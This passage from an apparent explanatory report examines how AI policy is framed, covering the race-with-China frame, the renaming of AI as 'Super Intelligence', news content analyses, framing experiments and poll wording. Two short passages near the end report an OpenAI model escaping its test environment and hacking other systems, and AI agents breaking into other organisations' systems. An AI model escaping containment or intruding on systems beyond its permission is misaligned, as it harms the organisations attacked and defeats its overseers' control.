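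In the full model, a high enough C makes it rational to pause alone, while a low C makes a race the only stable outcome. The result also depends on the assumed probability. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk, C would have to exceed 49 in the simplified version. The American Enterprise Institute's objection is therefore a good argument against stopping alone, but it does not rule out a joint pause that each side could verify.

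### One frame, opposite remedies

Cruz talks about China to argue against regulation, but many Democrats use the same frame to argue for it, saying that well-designed guardrails would help America win. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched his SAFE Innovation plan for legislation in 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and write the rules for AI. The Genesis Mission order applies the frame to public spending rather than regulation.

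Trump has drawn different conclusions from similar concerns, which shows that defining a problem does not determine its remedy. In May 2026 he postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. *Fortune* (2026) reported that less than two weeks later he signed an order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if developers agreed.

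The weighted-sum model shows what the Democrats are trying to do. The voter who had heard a month of speeches about China gave the race a weight of 0.8 and scored the testing law at −2 on it, for an overall attitude of −1.0. If a senator convinces this voter that tested models would sell better abroad, and the score on the race rises to +1, the attitude becomes 0.6 + 0.8 = +1.4 with the weights unchanged. But if the senator makes listeners care more about the race without convincing them that testing helps, the speech will reduce support for the law.

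Diagnosis and remedy often go together. Chueri and Törnberg found that parliamentarians who called AI a threat to workers mostly wanted regulation, while those who called it an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. But politicians could pair them differently on another issue, so researchers should code diagnosis and remedy separately. Otherwise, they will count every speech about beating China as a speech against regulation.

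### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in everything except statutes. The order gives the new term the definition that artificial intelligence already has in federal law. That looks like equivalency framing, since anyone who knows the definition can translate one term into the other. When a reporter asked in November whether AI had caused a failure that grounded flights nationwide, the homeland security secretary replied that "we call it 'SI' around here", a correction that gave no information about the failure (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

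However, most people don't know the definition, and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities. Someone who hears that an agency uses Super Intelligence to sort applications could reasonably think the software is far more capable than it is. The White House justified the new name by saying that it better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress, which is a matter of emphasis. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that even the old name put too much stress on intelligence and too little on artifice.

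The change therefore resembles the survey questions about "welfare" and "poor people", where two labels seem interchangeable but may bring different things to mind. It also makes the catastrophic risk frame harder to express, because a ban on superintelligence would cover every spam filter under the order's definition. Representative Ted Lieu has said Congress will keep the term for models close to superintelligence in the usual sense. The legal equivalence may not last either, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

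### What content analyses have found

Some of the best-known counts of frames predate ChatGPT. Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman identified 14 frames in four American and British outlets between 2010 and 2021, and in another study compared the *Washington Post* with Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. An earlier analysis of *The New York Times* covered 1986 to 2016. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes that analysis as showing a shift from optimism to criticism. Anthis and colleagues, however, say it found both growing fear of losing control and hope for uses such as health care.

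More recent news coverage focuses less on existential risk than on most other AI risks. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. They could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages, so the ranking mostly describes free news.

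The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), using the same news database and period. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental effects.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. Language models extracted a moral from each of 8,924 articles about AI, and from 4,000 others for comparison. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for how negative the articles were reduced the gap to 5.0 points. In North America, 33 per cent of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 per cent of articles about other subjects.

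Piper and Pearman conclude that the caution largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting. The comparison with other subjects supports them, but articles that warn about AI usually sound negative for that reason, so controlling for tone may remove some of the difference they wanted to measure.

Parliamentary speeches are more optimistic. Of the responses proposed in the speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied, 55.2 per cent were investment or other help for adoption, 21.8 per cent regulation, 20.6 per cent training and 2.3 per cent compensation. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while more than three-quarters of those from liberal, conservative and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity.

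These figures cannot be used to rank the three policy frames, because the researchers counted different things: risks, morals and proposals about work. The recent news samples also end in autumn 2024, before the orders and campaigns described above.

Counts of frames in the news do not measure the frames' effects on readers, who may skip an article, reject its argument or have heard it many times before.

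## Whether these frames change opinion about AI

Few framing experiments deal with AI, and most of those tested hopeful or alarming frames for the technology in general rather than arguments about a particular law. Pollsters have asked about policy choices far more often, but their questions can also frame those choices.

### Short messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe made an early test of the race frame in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. They told every participant that leading analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some participants then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official and called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third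 gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI to benefit everyone.

Participants then judged two policies: investing more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and cooperating with China even if America gave up some advantages. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Since the Hawking article also warned of war, the warning alone can't explain the result. The speaker or the wording may have mattered, or the result may be due to chance, since it was one of six comparisons. The official's article may have had no clear effect because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race.

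Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two one-sentence frames on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One frame was that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and the other was that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.50 with no frame, 2.59 with the hopeful sentence and 2.41 with the warning. A later team put support for developing AI in the same three conditions at 58, 59 and 55 per cent.

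Neither sentence made a significant difference compared with no frame. The two framed groups did differ from each other, but the effect (*d* = 0.17) was smaller than the average of 0.41 in the meta-analysis of political framing. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, though they seemed to reinforce a matching sentence. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the warning with film villains such as the Terminator.

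Some participants read both sentences, making this one of the few experiments to present opposing AI frames together. Their average was 2.55, not significantly different from that of either one-sided group. Each frame had very little effect alone, so the experiment can't show whether opposing frames cancel out or whether a strong AI frame would outweigh a weak one.

### Longer articles

In May 2024 a team at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans, using material closer to real news. All participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one on its risks. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, policing and education. The table shows how each article changed average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the definition alone.

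| Question | Benefit article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care and so on be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

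The second and third rows are identical, although they report answers to different questions. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so the exact effect on support for development is uncertain.

The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply this rule to the comparison group, which had no article to read. That group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the benefit article and 877 for the risk article. If the groups started out equal, the article groups lost roughly a third of their members. Those who remained were probably more patient, and perhaps more interested in AI, so some of the difference from the comparison group may reflect who they were rather than what they read. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable, because both groups lost their fastest readers.

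Each article also contained many claims. A reader of the risk article might have reacted to surveillance, unfeeling robots or children who never learn to write, and the results can't show which. Beliefs about what AI would do changed the most, so much of the effect may have been persuasion rather than framing.

The article on AI's benefits made people more favourable to AI but no less favourable to regulation. This was not a fair test of the innovation-versus-regulation frame, because the article praised AI without claiming that rules would delay those benefits.

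### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the catastrophic risk frame say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either extinction, present harms or benefits. A comparison group read none.

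The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured this concern by asking whether AI could cause the harms, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be. The p-values below give the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

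| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

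Six of the seven estimates go against the hypothesis, though only one of them is significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, supports it but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. But 0.051 is hardly different from 0.049, and the best reason to doubt the fall is that it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

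The experiments showed no consistent distraction effect, but a small one remains possible. In the third experiment, the estimate and uncorrected p-value for impact imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a large effect unlikely in this setting.

The hypothesis also applies to institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a newspaper has limited space and a Senate committee has limited time. Extinction warnings could crowd out other subjects in newspapers and committees even if no reader became less worried about those subjects. The experiments address the claim about readers' concern, at least in the short term, but not the claim about institutions.

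### Which warnings people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, jobs ranked highest, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

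This method, known as best-worst scaling, forces people to choose, which helps when they would otherwise rate everything highly. But it measures only relative perceived strength, so the ranking would look the same whether all the messages were persuasive or none were. Nobody measured support for a policy with and without a message. The aim was to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people are not always good at predicting what would make them act. The results are closer to the pretests that Chong and Druckman used to sort frames than to their experiments.

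Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change a theme's average. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A score of zero means that messages were chosen as best and worst equally often.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They argue in the paper that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, so they had a strategy to defend. But they believe existential risk is real, so they were not trying to discredit the warning about it, which came last.

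Later evidence complicates the advice. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a messaging firm held in July and August 2026. Conservatives and liberals both found the same case for safety rules appealing. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Extinction may therefore work better as the end of an argument than as a slogan, although focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to settle this.

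Both tests came before attention to AI risk surged in September 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by then AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and industry leaders were calling for slower development. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found at the end of that month that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though they were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

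YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Such trends don't show how much of the change came from framing and how much from events. People who read that AI agents had broken into real companies, for example, learned something new about AI, whether or not anyone stressed extinction.

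These polls don't contradict the ranking of messages either, because someone can worry about extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling. But the low score from October 2025 is no longer a reliable guide to how people would respond.

### How poll questions frame the choice

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans to choose between safety and speed. Vigers and Lall report Gallup's version in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The research firm Change Research asked in March 2025, for its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, and again in April 2026, as Swartz explains in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Balara (2025) covers a Fox News poll in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Goddard (2026) summarises a Politico poll in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

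| Source | Safety option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Maintain safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80 to 9 per cent |
| Change Research, 2025 | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules to promote innovation, even if risk rises | 62 to 20 per cent |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Move fast to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 per cent |
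| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Avoid stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, 2026 | Slow down to reduce the risk to humanity, and potentially fall behind | Do not slow down | Split |

Gallup's wording favored the safety side in several ways. To "maintain" rules sounds moderate, while developing AI "as quickly as possible" sounds reckless. The safety option also mentioned data security, which matters to many people who care little about AI safety. Gallup didn't specify which rules it meant or how much slower development would be, and a voter might accept a delay of two weeks but not two years.

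Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October 2026, when the question mentioned no drawback. That is lower than Gallup's 80 per cent, perhaps because people content with the present rules would choose to maintain them but not to add more.

The Politico result is the main exception to the pattern. In that poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Mentioning China or foreign rivals doesn't explain the split by itself, because majorities still favoured caution when the Fox News and April 2026 questions did the same. People may object more to slowing down than to stricter rules. Opinion may also have shifted by September, when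 Trump was publicly rejecting a slowdown. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to randomly assign different versions of the question within the same survey.

The alternative offered in a survey question can affect answers even more than the wording. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the only other option was no regulation. When the other option was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative included safeguards.

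These results could have arisen without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. Campaigners for a ban could quote the 63 per cent, and their opponents the 21 per cent. The 78 per cent support for standards over no regulation doesn't guarantee the same support for an actual bill, because the institute favours regulation and its standards option specifically promised to prevent AI from making bioweapons or escaping human control.

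### Why people want both leadership and rules

Polls about the race with China can seem to contradict these findings. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. More than a third gave it a 10. RAND concludes that the public sees winning the race as a top national priority, but RAND didn't ask people to rank AI leadership against anything else.

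The size of this majority also depends on which answers the pollster counts. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent consider American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 per cent call it somewhat important. The combined 77 per cent is close to the 79 per cent in Gallup's survey who said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

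Since 80 per cent of Gallup's respondents also wanted to maintain safety rules, at least 59 per cent must have given both answers (79 + 80 − 100). A voter can consistently value both leadership and safety. Some may also think rules would help American companies, or at least not slow them enough to lose the lead. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation with China was only −0.05, so a person's view on one was almost no guide to their view on the other.

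In the weighted-sum model, answers to a question about leadership show only that people give the race some weight, so a politician can't infer from the 72 per cent that people oppose regulation.

A conjoint experiment gets closer to measuring the weights. Researchers show people pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, then estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal promoted innovation or safety, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare.

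Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win, roughly 56 to 44 per cent. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The gap is far smaller than Gallup's 80 to 9, partly because some pairs shared the same objective and people were also weighing other features. The preference for safety was clear in six countries, including the United States, but not statistically significant in China.

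Participants preferred safety even after reading a balanced introduction, which suggests that the preference doesn't depend on hearing only about risks. But they all read the same kind of introduction, so the experiment can't show how much a month of speeches about China or about extinction would change the result.
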